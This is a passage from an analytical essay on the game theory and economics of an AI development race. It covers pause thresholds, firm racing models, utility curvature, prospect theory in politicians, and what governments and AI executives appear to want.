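That ratio is central to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the August 2026 essay that treats the race as a stag hunt. If neither side builds superintelligence, each has a payoff of 0. Winning is worth W and catastrophe −D. If one side pauses, the other can build alone and expect (1 − q)W − qD. Pausing is better for it if q is greater than

W / (W + D).

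This threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold, and a mutual pause is stable above it.

The essay calls it conservative to assume that catastrophe is at least 9 times as bad as winning is good, since catastrophe means losing control of the future and probably extinction. A commenter disagrees, arguing that winning could mean using the reachable universe's resources for one's own values, which might be worth more than the loss from everyone dying.

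This disagreement is partly about the shape of utility. Suppose each side has 10 units of resources today, the winner would have 10,000, and catastrophe would be as bad as having 1 unit.

| Utility | Catastrophe compared with winning | Risk above which a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.001 times as bad | 99.9% |
| Square root | 0.02 times as bad | 98% |
| Logarithm | A third as bad | 75% |
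| γ = 2 | 9 times as bad | 10% |

With γ = 2, the utility curve alone produces the essay's ratio of 9 to 1, because the actor already has most of what resources could give it. An actor with logarithmic or linear utility can reach the same threshold only if it considers extinction far worse than poverty. Many people do, so the essay's conclusion doesn't require steeply diminishing returns. But someone who rejects both assumptions should expect a mutual pause to fail even when building is very dangerous.

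In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also ask when a moratorium would be in a state's interest. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that races is faster but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. That figure is based on expert surveys. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, so the two states still compete when both pause.

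Their formulas give two thresholds for each state. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only above about 8.9 times. Between these thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the states need to trust each other in order to pause.

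A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader may pause while its rival keeps racing. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. It should pause once a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state should keep racing until that ratio passes about 3.6. Between these two thresholds, the leader's pause gives its rival a chance to overtake it by cutting corners, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

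Concave utility reduces the winner's advantage, W, if the loser keeps something. If the loser has 100 of 10,000 units, W is 0.5 for a state with logarithmic utility and 0.99 for one with linear utility. Between equally capable states, the minimum loss from catastrophe that makes a mutual pause stable then falls from 1.6 to 0.3 with logarithmic utility and barely changes with linear utility. States of either kind can still reach a stable pause if they consider catastrophe bad enough.

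### Firms that race at a loss

The risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone doesn't always deter competitors from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

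Suppose two equal firms each value winning at 10 and catastrophe at −50, and racing has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −11.5. If one firm quits and the other continues with the same risk, the firm that quit expects −15. Both would be better off if neither built AGI, but each does worse by quitting alone.

Diminishing returns wouldn't necessarily discourage racing. If the firms valued winning at 1 instead of 10, each would still expect slightly more from racing than from quitting. The lower value would matter if each firm's participation added to the danger. A firm that valued winning at 10 would then stay out only if joining raised the total risk from 30 to more than 36 percent, while one that valued it at 1 would stay out if the risk rose above 31 percent.

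In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much of the catastrophe risk comes from competition for the prize. In the model, a catastrophe caused by any of three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. The labs still get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that limits the computing power each uses for research. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule.

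The labs hurry for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own part of the extra danger it creates, and each improves its odds of winning the prize by arriving earlier. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. When Gan averages over the two orders in which the two forces could be removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, they fall to 69 and 44 percent.

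These results suggest that dividing the prize could make development much safer even if the labs gained nothing from the insurance. But the results depend on how strongly the labs respond to the contest. Gan didn't measure this, but assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and inferred how strong the contest must be to make them do so.

### Restraint without diminishing returns

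Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that firms that care only about profit can sometimes restrain themselves. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm from it that they care about. Each firm's profit rises with its own AI's capability and falls with its rival's.

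The result depends on the danger of racing. In one of their numerical examples, safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time. A firm that slows down while its rival continues at full speed gives up growth of 1.0, because it also loses ground. If disasters occur at a constant rate while AI is ahead of safety, these two numbers divide the possibilities:

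| Rate of disaster | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, because the extra profit outweighs the danger |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Both racing and restraint are stable |
| Above 1.0 | Restraint is stable, but a race at full speed is not |

In the middle range, each firm slows down if it expects the other to respond by slowing down too, and races if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 1.0, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

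The firms hold back because a disaster would end a stream of profits they expect to last a long time, not because of diminishing returns. They maximise expected profit, and each additional unit of capability raises profit by more than the last. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain. Concave utility would also help. With a constant rate of disaster, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5 if firms valued the square root of their profits.

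Disaster also wipes out every lab's gains in Gan's model, yet those labs race. One important difference is that they each choose a fixed share of computing power for research, so none can slow down on the condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, watch each other and respond. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a new model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint may then survive only if the rival's delay in reacting is short enough. Outside evaluators could shorten that delay by reporting on unreleased models.

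*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two countries, whose cooperation can be extended by cheaper monitoring and faster responses. *The Suicide Region* (2025) takes a less optimistic view of private incentives, arguing that the race will stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. It calculates how much legal liability would make waiting worthwhile again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of losing their own future profits can be enough to stop firms from racing, but only if the danger is high and the firms recognise it.

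### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Even a decision-maker with no rivals would have to decide how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep what it has gained.

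As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further growth. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Society should stop when that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

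The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop at a ratio of 5. Today's ratio is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The rows are Jones's own except the one for 1.25, which follows from Jones's formula and uses the value Freeman and Groom propose for the United Kingdom.

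| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. If γ is 2, society should accept at most a 7 percent risk of extinction, even for infinite consumption. Measurements of γ cluster around 1, so the acceptable risk is very uncertain.

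Logarithmic utility gives rivals a strong reason to share a large surplus, but it also makes the surplus worth a considerable risk of extinction. Two rivals with logarithmic utility could therefore cooperate on a very dangerous project. If γ is 2 or more, rivals have reason both to share and to be cautious.

Longer lives change the results because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. They directly offset the risk of dying, so even a society with γ = 3 would accept about a one-in-four chance of extinction to double life expectancy. Caring more about the future strengthens this effect. A society with γ = 2 that discounts the future very little would accept a 3 percent risk for infinite consumption alone, but a 91 percent risk if people also lived longer.

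In these figures, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. It might also be better to wait until safety research has reduced the danger. Jones also assumes a decision-maker with no rival. Currie, who expects real AI development to be competitive, adds a race to this kind of model in a student thesis.

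The prospect of longer lives is a reason to build AI, but not necessarily to win a race, since both sides could benefit from a joint project's medical advances. Speed might matter more to individual decision-makers. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether someone in power dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. That person would have a reason to oppose a long pause, but a joint project that moved just as fast would serve them equally well.

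## What heads of government, states and company leaders appear to want

A few people will decide whether to race for advanced AI or share it, and their reasons may have little to do with how much their country or company would gain. A president might care most about the next election, and a founder about influence or a long life. Nobody can observe their utility curves directly, so we have to infer them from their choices, their statements and experiments on similar people.

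### What a decision to race reveals

An observer can infer very little about the shape of an actor's utility from its decision to race. An actor should hold back if the reliability of the bargain, d, is at least p / p*. If it races, the observer can therefore conclude only that d × p* is less than p, and normally doesn't know any of the three numbers.

Suppose a government thinks it has an even chance of winning 10,000 units by racing, and its rival offers to split them equally. With logarithmic utility, the government should accept only if it thinks the rival is at least 54 percent likely to keep the deal. The threshold is 71 percent with square-root utility and almost 100 percent with linear utility. A government that puts the likelihood at only 40 percent will race in all three cases, so its choice is evidence of distrust and almost no evidence about the shape of its utility.

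An actor's choice between racing and sharing is more informative about its utility when it trusts the other side to keep the bargain. If a government thought a sharing offer was 90 percent reliable and still raced with even odds of winning, its utility over resources could not be logarithmic or even square-root. A government that accepted a quarter of the prize instead of racing at even odds could not have linear utility, unless it expected the race to be very destructive. No government has yet received an offer like either of these.

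O'Neill has a similar complaint about research on past leaders. Scholars often call a leader risk-acceptant because he chose an uncertain course over a predictable one, but even a very cautious person will choose the uncertain course if its expected utility is higher. The examples also tend to be failures. O'Neill remarks that one might find an analysis of Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion, but not of his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis. If researchers mostly study gambles that went wrong, leaders will look more reckless than they are.

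O'Neill suggests comparing the chances of success that different people require before they gamble, rather than measuring each person against risk neutrality. This method doesn't require a unit for measuring resources. Researchers could use it to compare officials in Washington and Beijing, or officials and founders, by asking what chance of winning would justify refusing an equal share. Research that O'Neill cites found that people's attitudes to risk are fairly consistent within one type of danger, such as financial or physical, but not across types. A founder who takes large financial risks might therefore be cautious about war or extinction.

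### How politicians respond to gains and losses

Expected utility theory assumes people care about where they end up. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, assumes they care about gains and losses from some reference point, often their present situation. Vis (2011), in *Prospect theory and political decision-making*, describes its central finding as that people are risk-averse when they face gains and risk-accepting when they face losses. The theory also holds that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

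The best-known test concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others choose between 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The options are the same in both versions, but people usually prefer the certain option when the choice is described in terms of lives saved and the gamble when it is described in terms of deaths.

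In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a problem of this type to 154 serving members of parliament, 82 from Belgium, 43 from Canada and 29 from Israel. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 percent of the politicians chose the gamble when the problem was about gains, and 80 percent when it was about losses. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. No fixed utility curve over lives saved can explain such a large change, because the number of lives at stake is the same in both versions.

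The politicians gambled slightly more often than the citizens in both versions, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The wording had a much clearer effect in some countries than in others. In Belgium, the share of politicians who gambled rose from 41 to 83 percent. In Israel it rose from 53 to 69 percent, which was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

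Other experiments confirm that politicians respond differently to gains and losses, but their results differ from those of Sheffer and colleagues on how politicians compare with other people. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament choices with real rewards and hypothetical political choices. The politicians departed from expected utility theory as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. *How politicians make decisions under risk* likewise reports that politicians were less risk-averse about gains and less risk-seeking about losses than students were.

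Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* reviews research on whether political elites think differently from the public. It cites a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which found that experiments usually have similar effects on both groups. The groups' differences were typically in their attitudes rather than in how they made decisions, and arose mostly because elites were older, better educated and more often male. So research on ordinary people's decisions is probably a reasonable guide to how politicians decide.

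Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether sunk costs influence politicians. They described a $500 million loan programme that had returned less than the government expected, and asked whether to spend another $100 million to recover the shortfall. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent would have continued, compared with 71 percent of citizens. This is weak evidence that governments will persist with an expensive AI race because they have already spent so much on it. Politicians were no more likely to continue when the shortfall was $200 million than when it was $50 million (81 and 86 percent). Officials in the story also predicted that the extra money would recover the whole shortfall, and some politicians may have believed them.

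The legislators in these experiments rarely make decisions about war, and the stakes were far smaller than the future of a country. Individual leaders can also differ from the average. *Who takes risks?* (1997) found that some people were especially willing to take risks for gains, and others were especially unwilling to take risks when facing losses, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. The paper concludes that people who study international conflict need to consider leaders' characters as well as how leaders frame a conflict.

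### What counts as a loss in an AI race

If prospect theory is right, an actor's willingness to share depends on what it already considers its own. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at about x^0.88, and a loss of the same size at about −2.25 × x^0.88. The table applies these estimates to an equal split of 10,000 units, assuming the loser gets at least 1 unit.

| What the actor regards as its own | How it sees half the prize | p* |
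|---|---|---|
| The 10 units it has today | As a large gain | 55% |
| Half of the prize | As what it deserves | 69% |
| The whole prize | As a large loss | 46% |

An actor that expects an equal share is the least willing to race, because losing would take away something it already counts as its own, while winning would only add a bonus. An actor that expects to dominate will race even if it is slightly more likely to lose than to win. A country that leads in AI may see an equal split as a loss, while a country that is behind may see it as a gain. The leader could then be harder to satisfy than the challenger, even if both respond to gains and losses in the same way.

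All three thresholds are far below the 92.5 percent for logarithmic utility. With an exponent of 0.88, the curve for gains is almost a straight line, equivalent to a γ of 0.12. But Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on choices about modest sums of money, and estimates of γ from data on income and happiness cluster around 1. The order of the thresholds is therefore more reliable than their levels.

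The table also leaves out how people misjudge probabilities. In prospect theory, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With the 1992 estimates for gains, a 10 percent chance counts as about 19 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 71 percent. This would make a weak competitor keener to race and a strong favourite more willing to settle. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, note that research on foreign policy typically ignores this part of the theory. Such misweighting may matter less for politicians than for the public, since Vis and Stolwijk report that Dutch members of parliament were less prone to it than students.

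Researchers also have to work out which reference point a leader is using. Linde and Vis tested two, votes and policy, and found that votes appeared to matter more. A head of government might therefore see an AI agreement as a loss if it meant fewer votes, even if it made the country much richer.

### Gambling to keep office

*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) provides more direct evidence that ambition affects risk-taking. Sheffer and Loewen gave 440 local politicians in the United States a version of the disease problem. Reminding them of their accountability to voters made them more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to run again. In the earlier study of three parliaments, a similar reminder had no clear effect. There, 54 percent of the politicians who were reminded chose the gamble, compared with 60 percent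 of those who were not.

Some political scientists have a theory of how a leader's wish to stay in office could lead to war. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses how citizens can control a leader who knows more than they do about a foreign conflict. If citizens remove leaders who lose wars, a leader who is already losing has a reason to keep fighting. Making peace would mean certain removal, but fighting on might bring a lucky victory that saves the leader's career, and citizens suffer most of the harm if it doesn't.

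Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that this can happen even when everybody has the same information. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office, and needs the support of more than half of a group of people who can remove him. A better result in the conflict makes each of them more likely to support him. If the leader's country gets a fraction x of what is at stake, and the group has n members, the leader's chance of staying in office is about

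Φ(√n × (x − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A small improvement is worth little when removal is almost certain, a lot when the leader is close to the threshold, and little again when his position is safe. The leader is therefore risk-seeking below the threshold and risk-averse above it.

For example, a leader with 200 supporters to satisfy has an 8 percent chance of surviving if the country gets 40 percent. An even gamble between 20 and 60 percent has the same average but raises his chance to 46 percent. If the country already gets 60 percent, his chance is 92 percent, and an even gamble between 40 and 80 percent would reduce it to 54 percent.

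The next table uses the formula to calculate p* for a race for 10,000 units. An actor whose chance of winning is higher than p* would race rather than accept the share on offer.

| Share on offer | Leader who cares only about office | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 40% | 90% |
| 45% | 24% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 92.5% |
| 55% | 76% | 55% | 94% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% | 94% |

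This leader is more reckless than an actor with linear utility when offered less than half, but almost as cautious as one with logarithmic utility when offered 60 percent. Small changes in the terms could therefore determine whether an agreement is possible, even though they would hardly matter to the country.

In the model, supporters in one country may also demand more than those in the other. Suppose one leader needs 50 percent to have an even chance of staying in office, while the other needs 67 percent. These needs add up to 117 percent, so they can't both be met. When the stronger side makes the offers, the model predicts that it won't concede enough to stop its rival from gambling. If the second leader needed only 40 percent, the needs would add up to 90 percent, and the two sides would settle.

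### Germany's gamble in 1917

Goemans and Fey test the model against Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. On 18 December 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked the warring countries to state their peace terms. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparations and an end to Prussian militarism. On 9 January 1917, German leaders chose the submarine campaign, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

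By then Germany's leaders were pessimistic about winning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned that great military strokes alone would not be enough. But an ordinary compromise also threatened them. The landowners, industrialists and officials who dominated German politics feared the growing strength of the Socialists and were unwilling to reform the political system. They hoped to reward the working class with conquered land, and to avoid raising taxes by making other countries pay for the war. Many of them thought a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy.

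British leaders could satisfy their people in another way, by extending the vote. In 1918 Parliament more than doubled the electorate, in an act that the government had begun preparing during the war. British leaders were also confident of eventual victory, so according to Goemans and Fey they preferred to let Germany gamble rather than offer terms generous enough to prevent the gamble.

The case shows that leaders can gamble with a country's future partly to protect their own position, but not that this was the decisive reason. German leaders also believed that time favoured their enemies and that they had no prospect of success if the war continued after 1917. If the only alternative is a peace as bad as defeat, p* is zero for every shape of utility, so even a very cautious government would gamble. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how Germany's leaders would have responded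 to a better British offer.

Goemans and Fey chose a single case because statistical tests would need detailed information about leaders' utilities and the results they expected. They cite other research showing that a war's outcome affects whether leaders keep power. This supports one step of the argument but doesn't establish whether leaders usually gamble for this reason.

Whether leaders have a political reason to race for AI depends largely on how their supporters judge success. If supporters only want to be richer than today, both leaders can succeed easily. Suppose each needs to double the country's resources from 10 units to 20. Together they need only 0.4 percent of the 10,000 units, so neither has a political reason to race once a reliable share is available. If supporters instead want their country to have more than its rival, the leaders can't both succeed, however large the surplus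 is, because each needs more than half of the total.

Voters might also reward caution. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. These voters might welcome an agreement to slow down, but the poll doesn't show whether they would forgive a president who signed one if the United States then fell behind China.

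### How states have behaved

Measuring a whole state's attitude to risk is even harder than measuring a leader's. *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (Weitsman and Shambaugh, 2002) found that democracies were more risk-averse than other states, while states in transition from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks. It used an indicator by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. A later measure from the same line of research treats a state as cautious if its policies keep the danger of attack close to the minimum. O'Neill objects that a state could be in that position through luck, or because its safest policy was also the best for other reasons.

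How quickly returns diminish also depends on what a government wants the resources for. A tenth of the surplus from AI might be ample for hospitals, schools and pensions, but too little to deter a rival with nine times as much. The same government could therefore be cautious about income but willing to gamble for military power. A large increase in welfare spending, or a peaceful trade policy, would be little evidence of how it would behave in a race.

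O'Neill describes a test of risk aversion for people who want several things that have no common unit. Suppose someone likes both a sports car and a speedboat. One gamble gives an even chance of both or neither, and the other gives an even chance of only the car or only the boat. Both gambles give a one-half chance of getting each item, so a preference for the car over the boat can't affect the choice. Someone who chooses the second gamble to be sure of getting one item is risk-averse.

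The example of the car and the boat could also apply to a state, with wealth and independence as the two goods. A race between great powers resembles the first gamble, since the winner may get both and the loser neither. A government that would rather be certain of keeping one of them is cautious in this sense, even though nobody can say how much wealth its independence is worth.

Comparing states' choices also gives limited evidence about their attitudes to risk. Britain and France intervened in Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956, while the United States stayed out. The political scientist Rose McDermott concluded that the British and French were risk-acceptant, as prospect theory would predict for countries facing losses. O'Neill accepts at most that they were more risk-acceptant than the Americans. Even that conclusion requires a sensible way to match outcomes across the countries, because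 success and failure in Suez meant different things to each.

States have also shown restraint. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. This could mean that it had diminishing returns to power and was content with its position. But American leaders may also have thought that an attack would fail or be wrong. A state with linear utility would have held back too if it thought the chance of success was low enough.

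The United States also proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The episode illustrates the problem of trust better than it illustrates either side's utility, since both governments might have preferred a reliable agreement to an arms race.

Rivals have sometimes agreed not to compete for a prize. In 1959, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, set aside their disputes over territory and let them inspect each other's bases. But Antarctica offered little immediate wealth or military advantage, and no country could have used it to dominate the others. Any actor would prefer sharing to fighting if it stood to lose more by fighting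 than the prize was worth.

None of these cases closely resembles a choice between half of an enormous surplus and a gamble for all of it. They suggest that governments care a lot about security and political survival, but they can't show how much a government would value additional wealth once it felt safe.

### What founders and chief executives might want

Some company founders keep taking large risks after they have more money than they could easily spend. This behavior is consistent with linear utility, but also with several other shapes.

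Suppose a founder has $10 billion and can invest half of it in a venture that will either triple the investment or lose it all. She ends up with $20 billion if it succeeds and $5 billion if it fails. The table gives the chance of success above which she should invest.

| Utility over wealth | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Linear | 33% |
| Square root | 41% |
| Logarithm | 50% |
| γ = 2 | 67% |

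A founder who believes the chance is 70 percent should invest in all four cases. An outsider who thinks it is 35 percent might mistake her optimism for indifference to risk. We would need to know what she believed at the time to learn anything about her utility.

Even someone who could buy everything she wants for less than $1 billion might make the same investment, because she can afford it all whether the venture succeeds or fails. A small wish for influence, prestige or an interesting project could then be enough to make her invest. A person whose utility is nearly flat in money can therefore look like a gambler, as long as her losses never reach the steep part of the curve.

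After losing an AI race, a founder might have less influence but nearly the same personal comfort. Two founders who are equally rich and run equally ambitious companies could view that loss differently. One who mainly wants to determine how AI develops could see second place as close to total failure, and would have little use for a financial settlement. One who mainly wants AI to go well might be satisfied with a rival's success if the rival had similar values.

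Charitable giving is some evidence of whether very rich people want more resources for altruistic reasons. According to Forethought's figures, billionaires give away only a small part of what their wealth could earn. This suggests that most don't currently act as though an extra dollar is best spent on others, although some may plan to give later or see their companies as their main contribution.

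A wish to live much longer is another possible motive. A reply under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that most government decision-makers are not considering life extension, but that the heads of AI laboratories might be. This wish could affect how quickly someone wants to build AI, but it would not show how much they value resources.

Suppose AI would let people live almost indefinitely, and a ten-year delay would make it perfectly safe. A typical person in their forties has roughly a 0.3 percent chance of dying each year, and so about a 3 percent chance of dying during the delay. If they cared only about their own survival, they should wait if the risk of catastrophe from going ahead now were above 3 percent. Someone in their seventies might have a 3 percent chance of dying each year, or 26 percent over the decade, and so would accept a much higher risk to avoid waiting.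 By this reasoning, an elderly head of government has a stronger selfish reason to hurry than a younger founder.

### Why company leaders might support slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government, in an open letter, to back international work on the tools such a slowdown would require.

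The leaders' fear of catastrophe is enough to explain their support for a slowdown, though that support might also come from diminishing returns, since a person who is content with a large share has little to gain from risking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and Altman has said it is "not zero". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that only maximise profit can prefer to slow down together.

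Critics have suggested a less generous explanation, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. A company near the front could support a slowdown to preserve its lead, and one that was behind could do so to gain time.

The same leaders have continued to build more capable AI. Their concern may still be sincere, because an executive might want everyone to slow down but think that stopping alone would only let someone else take the lead. Continuing to build doesn't show that their utility is linear either. An executive with logarithmic utility who was sure of winning should prefer a secure half share to a race with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but nobody has offered these executives that choice.

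Binding financial commitments would be more informative. Suppose two equally matched founders agree that the winner will give the loser 1 percent of a 10,000-unit prize. This makes the race worth almost ten times as many guaranteed units to founders with logarithmic utility, but hardly changes its value to founders with linear utility. If founders eagerly signed such agreements while their chances of winning were still similar, that would be evidence of diminishing returns. Pledges to charity would be weaker evidence, because a founder might make them out of altruism or to improve the company's reputation.

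### What American and Chinese leaders have said

American leaders have often described AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. His administration's plan for AI, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

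Some company leaders use similar language. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Someone who cares about relative position has reason to slow a rival, but so does someone who fears what the rival would do with its power or wants to sell more products.

Chinese leaders have emphasised cooperation more. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

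Two governments with the same utility could make very different speeches, so we can't infer from their speeches that American leaders have linear utility and Chinese leaders concave utility. Trump's slogan is mainly a claim about the size of the winner's prize. If the winner would take everything, a cautious leader would have more reason to want a guaranteed share. A country that expects to lead also has less to gain from sharing than one that expects to follow.

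Leaders also have reasons to misstate what they want. A government that appears indifferent to risk may get a larger share in negotiations, and one that appears eager to cooperate may persuade its rival to slow down. At home, a promise to win can attract voters who would be satisfied with much less. Leaders' statements are most useful as evidence when backing them means giving something up. A government that let inspectors into its data centres, or accepted a limit on its computing power while it was ahead, would give far stronger evidence that it was willing to share than one that only praised cooperation.

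The table gives the shape that the evidence best supports for each kind of actor.

| Actor | Best-supported shape | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | S-shaped: willing to gamble when they face a loss or removal from office, cautious when their position is secure | Experiments by Sheffer and colleagues and by Linde and Vis; Goemans and Fey's study of Germany in 1917 | Moderate that losses increase risk-taking; low that office was decisive in 1917 or would be in an AI race |
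| States | Probably concave over security and self-rule; unknown over wealth far above today's level | American restraint from 1945 to 1949; Weitsman and Shambaugh's results for democracies | Low, because both fit other explanations and O'Neill's objections apply to the measurements |
| Company leaders and founders | Nearly flat for personal consumption; possibly linear or based on rank for influence | Continued risk-taking by people who are already rich; statements about winning and slowing down | Low, because optimism, fear of catastrophe and commercial interest could explain the same conduct |
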